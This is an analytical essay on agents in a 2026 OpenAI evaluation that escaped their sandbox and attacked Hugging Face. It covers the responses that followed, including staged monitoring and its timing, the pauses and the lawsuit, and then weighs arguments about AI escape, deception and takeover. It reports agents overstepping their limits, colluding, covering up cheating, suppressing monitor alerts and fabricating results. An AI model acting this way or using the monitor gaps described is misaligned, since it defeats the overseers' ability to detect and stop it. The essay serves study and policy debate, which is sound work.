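California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In the four historical cases, people noticed the harm within hours, but a hacked computer can keep working normally, so an AI developer may not know it has had an accident.

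### OpenAI's stop order and its new requirements

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It then paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access inside its research clusters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to restart. The company also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack.

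The same document, published on 18 August, set out new requirements. Before the accident, OpenAI had monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. It now required monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, used tools. The monitoring works in stages:

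1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's finding a concern.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

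On this schedule, about an hour could pass between detection and a pause, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days by California's count. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the accident.

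The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It set stricter standards for isolating risky work from the internet and from its other systems, though it was still putting them into practice on 18 August.

The rule lag for the monitoring requirement was at most 36 days, shorter than for any of the eight historical responses. The requirement bound OpenAI's staff, much as the ban on hand assembly bound the physicists at Los Alamos, but it did not bind any other developer.

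The requirement to monitor these evaluations was new and came after the accident, which OpenAI named as one of two causes. The other was the possible hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" abilities of this kind in the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy older than the accident, already required the company to slow development in that situation, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026).

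The accident still prompted part of the response. OpenAI halted research work straight after it, more than two weeks before the finding about Astra. A spokesperson later said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, the company added a separate rule that extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, clearly because of the new model. Either the accident or the new model could have led to the two-week training pause.

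### A second pause

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its requirements, one of its agents got past a limit on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. An Associated Press report at the time instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the next version of Astra, planned for October, because the model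 had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

The September accident was much smaller than July's, and OpenAI responded within days, but the accident showed that the August requirements had not closed every route to the internet. A requirement to monitor agents also protects people only if the agents cannot disable the monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to do this and to suppress alerts, according to the complaint as described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

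### Why California's AI law did not apply

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not cover the attack because it applies only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

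Such an exclusion can be defended only when the danger stays inside the test. Evaluators provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose, and a law that counted every alarming test result as an incident could punish the developers who test most thoroughly. If the exclusion had been limited to events that harm no outsider, it would have protected ordinary testing, and the law would still have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

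Even if the law had applied, it would have added little in this case. Its 15-day deadline, counted from 19 or 20 July, would have fallen on 3 or 4 August, about two weeks after OpenAI told the public, and the law requires a report only to the state. It would have mattered more for an accident that a developer preferred to keep quiet, and KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often that happens. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not done. The governor had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill and signed this one only after legislators softened it under pressure from industry.

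Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, drew a similar conclusion about regulation in general. He argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it was drafted before the accident. New York had finalised it by April 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Congress, some legislators have proposed compulsory independent security audits for the most powerful models, and others an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but neither counts as a rule because both are only proposals.

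### The White House accord and the federal practices

On 29 September, 78 days after the attack, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.) NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the voluntary accord covers internal controls and outside auditors and is legally unenforceable. The accident probably helped bring the accord about, but other events may have contributed. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had publicly called for outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown.

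More detailed federal guidance followed on 16 October, after 95 days. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from the federal standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents, and it defines two kinds of event:

- In a control incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator has set. It counts even if no outsider suffers.
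- A near-miss did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The July attack fits the first definition because OpenAI had instructed its agents to hack the software in the test but not to attack another company. The overload of OpenAI's internal service would also count, since agents had already broken their limits by then. These definitions apply even when the damage stays inside the developer's company.

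Several practices closely match what went wrong in July. Developers should confine agents to intended communication channels and assume that agents will often find security weaknesses. They should give outsiders a way to report incidents. After an incident, they should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. National Law Review adds that they should check whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also notify the affected organisations and report to the government.

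One recommendation has no counterpart in the historical cases. If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. A clumsy correction could reward a model for hiding what it does, a risk NASA did not face when it redesigned the Apollo hatch.

The evidence suggests that the practices did not originate with the accident. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST described them as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a year before the attack. They also built on a workshop that NIST held in May 2026. The introduction refers to incidents that "might occur" in training and evaluation but names none. The accident may have hurried the agencies or influenced the details, but they were already working on the subject.

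National Law Review expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. Voluntary guidance could then have some force without a new law, much as European guidance on first doses does when a national regulator decides whether to allow a trial. A court would have less reason to judge OpenAI's conduct in July by practices published in October.

### Four outside assessors

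On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes.

The terms differ widely. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

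Critics doubt that this is independent scrutiny. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of that pledge. The agreements do let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which will give readers some basis for judging its findings.

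Limited access had already hampered the investigation of the July attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That left out the warnings of late May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also spent only six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. By comparison, about 1,500 people supported the Apollo fire's Review Board. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the right to run the models involved, according to The Decoder.

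OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covered outside testing eight months before the attack, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) returned to the subject in May. The longer placements inside the company are newer. OpenAI says they support its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro concludes that political pressure forced the company to act. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it. He is right about the law, since nobody can enforce the accord, but a company can also have good reason to fear what legislators might do next.

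### How strong were the responses?

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 13 July | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation runs | 6 | Stop order |
| 18 August | OpenAI's requirements on monitoring and isolation | 36 | Binding on OpenAI's staff |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 42 | Enforceable demand for information |
| 16 September | OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents | 65 | Local practice |
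| By 25 September | OpenAI's second pause | At most 74 | Stop order |
| 29 September | White House accord | 78 | Voluntary commitment |
| 16 October | Ten federal practices | 95 | Voluntary guidance |
| 16 November | OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors | 126 | Local practice |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 | None unless a court makes an order |

OpenAI set every binding rule in the table and can relax any of them. Its disclosure framework commits the company to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", but OpenAI decides what the framework covers.

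State officials made early use of their powers to demand information. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena two days before OpenAI published its technical report. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The British drug regulator could attach a condition to a permit after the TGN1412 trial, but these state officials could not, because OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to run its evaluations.

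### Negligence or a warning shot?

California's lawsuit is the first by a state over the attack. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known flaws. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

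The state's AI law did not cover the accident, so Bonta relies on older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the fines.

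OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", meaning evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Responding to the lawsuit, a spokesperson said it singles out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A METR count reported by The Decoder supports this. It found 44 cases at major developers in which agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. Not all of these were as serious as the July attack, and a fault common to an industry can still be negligent, but the count suggests that a rule for OpenAI alone would be too narrow.

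The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports both Bonta's claim that the accident was foreseeable and OpenAI's description of it as a warning shot. These readings are compatible, because an accident can be foreseeable to the company that caused it and still be a warning to everyone else. Bonta's best evidence is OpenAI's own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some should have triggered an earlier response. In the company's defence, the agents used previously unknown software weaknesses, and the people who handled the July outage did not have all the information.

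OpenAI already had monitors that it considered effective, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. As at Los Alamos and NASA, the accident mainly made people willing to use knowledge they already had. A less expected finding was how readily hundreds of agents working on separate tasks would cooperate.

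## Would a more capable AI system leave anyone able to learn from its first serious accident?

After the July attack, OpenAI could still switch off its agents, read their messages and rewrite its own rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, think nobody will be able to do these things after the first serious failure of a much more capable system. They argued this ten months before the attack in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

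### The first-try argument

Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. If development continues, some company will build an AI system able to take over, meaning that it could overpower everyone who might try to stop it.
2. Developers do not write a model's aims directly. They train it until its behaviour scores well, and a system made this way will probably end up with aims they did not choose.
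3. While a system is too weak to take over, its developers can correct or delete it after a failure. Once it is strong enough, they cannot, so its first serious failure is also the last.
4. Developers can safely test only systems that are too weak to take over. These differ from the dangerous system in the respect that matters, which is whether an attempt to seize control would succeed.
5. Therefore, whatever method developers use to make the dangerous system safe has to work the first time.

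Yudkowsky and Soares compare developing a more capable AI system to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it to repair it after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to halt the development of such AI systems.

Engineers always test under conditions that differ somewhat from use. NASA's small samples did not burn like a whole cabin, and monkeys did not react to TGN1412 as men did. Premise 4 describes a worse problem, because a capable system might itself respond to the difference. Researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it appears to behave as intended during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power. Even repeated tests of such a system would show only how it behaves while people can still stop it.

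### The normal-technology reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable. They argue that the danger lies in power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that capability turns into power slowly. Electricity had no visible effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of trials only as far as safety allowed.

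Narayanan and Kapoor expect faults to appear while little is at stake. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important.

They also expect institutions to adapt. Among the companies testing driverless cars, Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the two researchers believe that poor safety contributed to both failures. If so, Uber's approach hurt its business regardless of how slowly federal regulators moved. But they also give social media as a counterexample, because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators have been slow to act.

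Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and relying on defences outside the model, such as access controls. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues unintended aims with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is too favourable to their side, because astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, while developers may not be able to find out for certain whether a system would seize control without building one that could.

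AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems without aligning them. The claim about slow spread matters most here, but it applies only to systems that gain power because people choose to adopt them. An agent that breaks into computers gains access nobody gave it, so it is not slowed down by offices and hospitals being cautious about adopting AI.

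### What both sides have said since July 2026

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the summer's accidents support their view. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and it reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small. They believe that control methods already known in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

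They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. The admission about evaluation is significant because, in the paperclip example, people decide how far to trust a system before they give it access to anything valuable. OpenAI's agents got out of a test before anyone had made that decision.

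According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly read the same accidents as a crisis of alignment. They expect agents to learn to reason covertly and later accidents to be more frequent and damaging. Security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim expertise in AI, is closer to the practitioners' view. They find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their experience with environmental scares, new risks usually resemble old ones and have readily available remedies.

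The July attack gives little reason to favour either Narayanan's view or Yudkowsky's, because both predict such failures. Narayanan expects small failures first, and Yudkowsky and Soares, as part of premise 3, expect weak systems to fail in ways that people survive. The attack does count against anyone who expected no such failures, and against anyone who thought the first AI agents to escape a test would be impossible to trace.

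In a Seoul talk he published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the world after such a discontinuity, so part of the dispute is about whether one will occur.

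### Would the harm be bounded?

The harm in July was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, but Dubach points out that this does not prove the agents could not have made one. Many people download software from the company, so a malicious change could have spread the harm well beyond it.

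It is therefore unclear what kept the harm small. A barrier may have stopped the agents, or they may have needed nothing but the answers to a test. Only a barrier would give any assurance about agents with broader aims.

Two scales rank such events by severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's accidents at Level 2, the middle of five warning levels that start at 0. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both on axes with arbitrary units. It then distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These scales help people discuss an accident, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely the next one is to be unsurvivable.

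Suppose that a share *q* of serious accidents is unsurvivable, and that accidents are independent of one another. Then:

- the first accident is survivable with probability 1 − *q*;
- on average, (1 − *q*)/*q* survivable accidents come before the first unsurvivable one.

If *q*, the chance that a serious accident is unsurvivable, is 10%, people have a 90% chance of surviving the first one and will have, on average, nine accidents to learn from before one they don't survive. If they learn well, *q* falls and they can expect more chances. This is roughly the world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

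Independence fails if a system acts only when nobody can stop it. Such a system causes no small accidents, so its first serious accident is unsurvivable however low *q* was among earlier systems. Let *s* be the probability that a dangerous system would wait in this way, and assume that *q* still applies if it does not. The chance that its first serious accident is survivable becomes:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)

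With *q* at 10%, this is 45% if *s* is 50% and 9% if *s* is 90%. We can't estimate *s* directly from the accident record, because a system that waits adds nothing to it.

Waiting successfully would be difficult, however, because the system would have to hide its intentions through training and testing and judge correctly when it could win. If it acted too early, people would see the failed attempt and could learn from it. The July agents were poor at hiding, which suggests that clumsy attempts may come first. But people caught these agents, so they may make AI systems in general look clumsier than they are.

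### Would the evidence survive?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to Dubach, and investigators also had the agents' messages. A developer can also keep an exact copy of a model and run it again under the same conditions as often as it likes. This gave the investigators an advantage that no earlier investigators had, since nobody could rerun the London trial, for example.

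That advantage is greatest when people can read what the model was doing. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to inspect a system's internals as one of the defender's strengths, but say its value depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in methods for interpreting it. Developers may give up some of this ability for better performance. Some models write out their reasoning as they work, and a design that made this reasoning unreadable would leave investigators with less evidence.

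Agents can also destroy evidence or avoid leaving it. An article in Breakthrough Journal lists covering up cheating among the July agents' tactics, and by October OpenAI's agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. The Apollo fire also destroyed evidence, but it did so indiscriminately. A system that edits its own logs could remove the specific evidence that would show an accident's cause, and investigators might then base a rule on the wrong cause.

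Any company can keep copies of its logs where agents cannot reach them. This would help, but the copies protect evidence only of actions that someone thought to record.

### Could anyone stop it?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the July agents reached the internet but never moved their weights, the numbers that make up a model, off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore stop every agent without outside help. If the agents had copied the weights to machines elsewhere, the company would have had to find each machine and get its owner to act.

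Engineers know many ways to make an AI system easier to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor list circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, fail-safes that return it to a safe state, and the rule of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. But companies may not use them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

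David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a lack of care at the company. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. Robinson's complaint is therefore harder to dismiss as part of the first-try argument, because the failings that alarmed him are ordinary ones. Mowshowitz concludes that, without a strong safety culture, companies determined to get round safety rules will succeed. His view of the companies is consistently harsh, but it fits the July case, in which OpenAI had suitable monitors and had not turned them on.

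People also have to know that they should stop something. OpenAI gave its first stop order six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, an Institute for Security and Technology interview, describes the most dangerous scenario as a loss of control so gradual that people notice it too late. *Engineering a Safer World* similarly treats loss of control as a process that may reinforce itself, and advises looking beyond the failed component to the systems that produced it.

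If people lose control gradually, premise 3 is wrong that a single line separates systems they can correct from systems they cannot. They would have many chances to step in. But among the four historical rules, those that an accident helped bring about came after a fire, a flash or a ward full of sick men. A slow loss of control might never produce an event that prompts anyone to order a stop.

### Would there be time before the next trial?

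The historical rules dealt with hazards that did not change. TGN1412 was no stronger in September 2007, when the European guideline took effect, than on the day of the trial. AI models, however, improve while people are writing rules about them.

One rough measure of this is task length, the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes at a given rate of success. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that task length was doubling roughly every four months. Taking four months as 120 days, it grows during a rule lag of *L* days by a factor of:

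2^(*L*/120)

| Response | Rule lag (days) | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring requirements | 36 | 1.2 times |
| British rule after TGN1412 | 49 | 1.3 times |
| Federal practices after the July attack | 95 | 1.7 times |
| SUBSAFE | 254 | 4.3 times |
| European guideline after TGN1412 | 537 | 22 times |
| Apollo redesign | About 620 | About 36 times |

Suppose an agent can complete eight-hour tasks on the day of an accident. If guidance arrived 95 days later, agents on this trend could complete tasks of about 14 hours. After 537 days, they could complete tasks of about 178 hours, or more than four working weeks. People would then be applying a rule based on the earlier agent to a very different one.

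The figures depend heavily on the doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates it at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Growth over 537 days would be about 65-fold at the faster rate and about 7-fold at the slower one. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which means much of the table cannot be checked.

A more basic limit is that task length measures how much work a model can do, and danger may not rise in proportion. An agent that can do month-long tasks is not necessarily 22 times as likely to escape as one that can do day-long tasks. It could be less likely to escape if developers' controls improve faster, or far more likely if some skill becomes dangerous only above a threshold. The formula gives more than billionfold growth when applied to the ten years after SL-1, and that figure should not be taken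 as a forecast.

Learning from an accident depends on how much the hazard grows before the next dangerous trial. A slow rule does less harm if the activity stops until the rule is ready. The Apollo redesign took far longer than the federal practices of 2026 did, but NASA flew no crew in the meantime, even though it was racing the Soviet Union.

The AI pauses were shorter and covered less. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, in which time task length grows by about 8% on the four-month trend. Anthropic paused too, but neither company could make other developers stop. If one developer waits while the rest continue, the next trial happens on schedule at another company.

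### Is a small accident a fair sample of a severe one?

OpenAI called the July attack a warning shot, which implies that people can learn something about a worse accident from a limited one. A limited accident can show that a danger exists. The Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from indications, which are documented cases. The July attack provided indications of deception and of agents gaining access without permission, so the evidence for these behaviours is no longer only theoretical.

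A small accident is a less reliable guide to how a severe one would unfold. The July agents were trying to get answers to a test, left thousands of traces and stayed on their developer's machines. An unsurvivable accident would probably differ in all three respects, because if the agents had hidden well and copied themselves elsewhere, the accident would have been harder to keep small. The accidents that people survive and study are therefore a biased sample of those that could happen.

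The bias also affects the remedies. If a developer finds agents cooperating on an unauthorised message board, blocking the board removes that route but doesn't change the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and the agent in the September accident got out to a chatbot. Agents that need to communicate, or that pursue a task at any cost, may look for another route each time one is closed.

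The developer can instead train the agents not to cooperate in this way. This removes the cause if it works, but it may only teach the agents to avoid behaviour that monitors recognise, which would make the next accident harder to see. Alerts could fall in either case, so a drop would not show which had happened. A better check is to test the retrained model in an unfamiliar setting, with different tools and other ways to break the rules, using detectors that played no part in the training. People could still stop the model in that setting, so even a good result would leave the fourth premise in place.

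A fix can work without removing the cause. At Los Alamos, distance protected the operators even when an assembly ran out of control. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point when they argue that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. Strict isolation protects people whatever an agent's aims are.

The comparison fails because an AI agent, unlike plutonium, can look for a way around its isolation. Agents in July used previously unknown software weaknesses, and better agents will presumably find more, so the isolation has to improve as they do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough.

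Their own later writing gives a reason for doubt. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, but that governments invest far too little in protecting against other kinds of disaster. The H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009 was about as clear a warning as anyone could ask for, with a known cause and a cheap remedy. At least 11 high-level panels then made specific recommendations on preparing for the next pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed.

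### Learning before the accident

If people cannot count on learning from a first accident, they need another way to find faults. One is the safety case, in which a developer argues in advance, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following fixed design rules made developers think hard enough about safety.

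*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope, which specifies the system, its safeguards and who may use it; the objectives, which define "safe enough"; the arguments that the system meets those objectives; and the evidence for the arguments. An independent reviewer examines the case before anyone decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise, whereas after an accident critics usually have to prove that something was wrong.

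Buhl and colleagues give an example in which risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a standard, so the case for its safety must rest mostly on reasoning. If *n* independent years of operation pass without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in ten million would take about 30 million system-years without a disaster.

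For weaker systems, the developer can simply argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and support this with tests of its capabilities. This argument stops working as capabilities grow. The developer then has to show that safeguards would hold, or that the system would not use its capabilities for harm. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. A safety case is therefore easier to make for a system whose accidents people could recover from than for the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

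In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. Both the July and September accidents happened before release, so a safety case due only at release would have come too late for either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

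*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. The paper argues that aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. It also criticises claims that cite evidence without explaining how the evidence supports them, and warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that approves a decision already made.

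Other critics doubt the method itself. Some engineers have long held that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe in them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, since having to argue for safety can distort their judgement. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes good practice fairly, but a company with billions of dollars invested in a training run has strong reasons to accept a weaker safety case.

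An engineer making a safety case first draws a boundary around the system, then states the conditions in which it will operate. Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance at York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that with advanced AI these steps immediately raise unsolved scientific questions about what agents are and how they behave. In the July test, for example, the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, which would have been outside any boundary that OpenAI drew.

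A safety case for that test might still have prevented the attack. It would have had to include the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and a reviewer would have asked for proof. OpenAI's staff had seen evidence in late May that the agents could reach it.
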